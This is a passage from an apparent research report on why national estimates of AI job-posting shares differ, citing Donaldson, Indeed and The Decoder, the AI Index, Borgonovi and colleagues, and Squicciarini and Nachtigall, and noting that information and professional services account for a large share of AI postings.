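National AI shares depend so much on definitions that figures from different studies shouldn't be compared directly. Donaldson ran three searches of the same database for the same years and got UK shares of 0.21%, 0.45% and 1.7%. On Indeed, 9.4% of UK postings mentioned AI or related tools by late June 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK's job market is splitting in two as AI demand surges* (2026). That is almost five times the AI Index figure for 2025, and growth over the roughly six months between the two figures is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The US share for 2022 is 0.84% under Borgonovi and colleagues' rule and 2.05% in the AI Index's chart of countries.

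Using one provider's data and one definition removes much of this problem, but coverage still varies. Donaldson estimates that around 85% of jobs advertised in the UK are posted online, and warns that Lightcast may miss large employers that recruit through closed platforms or personal contacts. The skills named in postings also differ between countries. Only 52% of the skills in Squicciarini and Nachtigall's database appeared in all four countries, even after they standardised spellings and software names. Jobs may require different skills in each country, or employers may word similar skills differently.

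Combining information and professional services avoids the dispute over computer services. Together, the two sectors placed an average of 49% of AI postings in the 14 OECD countries and at least 40% of specialist postings in the UK. Rough US estimates for 2025 put their combined share at about a third, with 16% from information and 18% from professional services. The definitions and years still differ too much to rank the countries, but the two sectors account for a large share of AI postings in each case.
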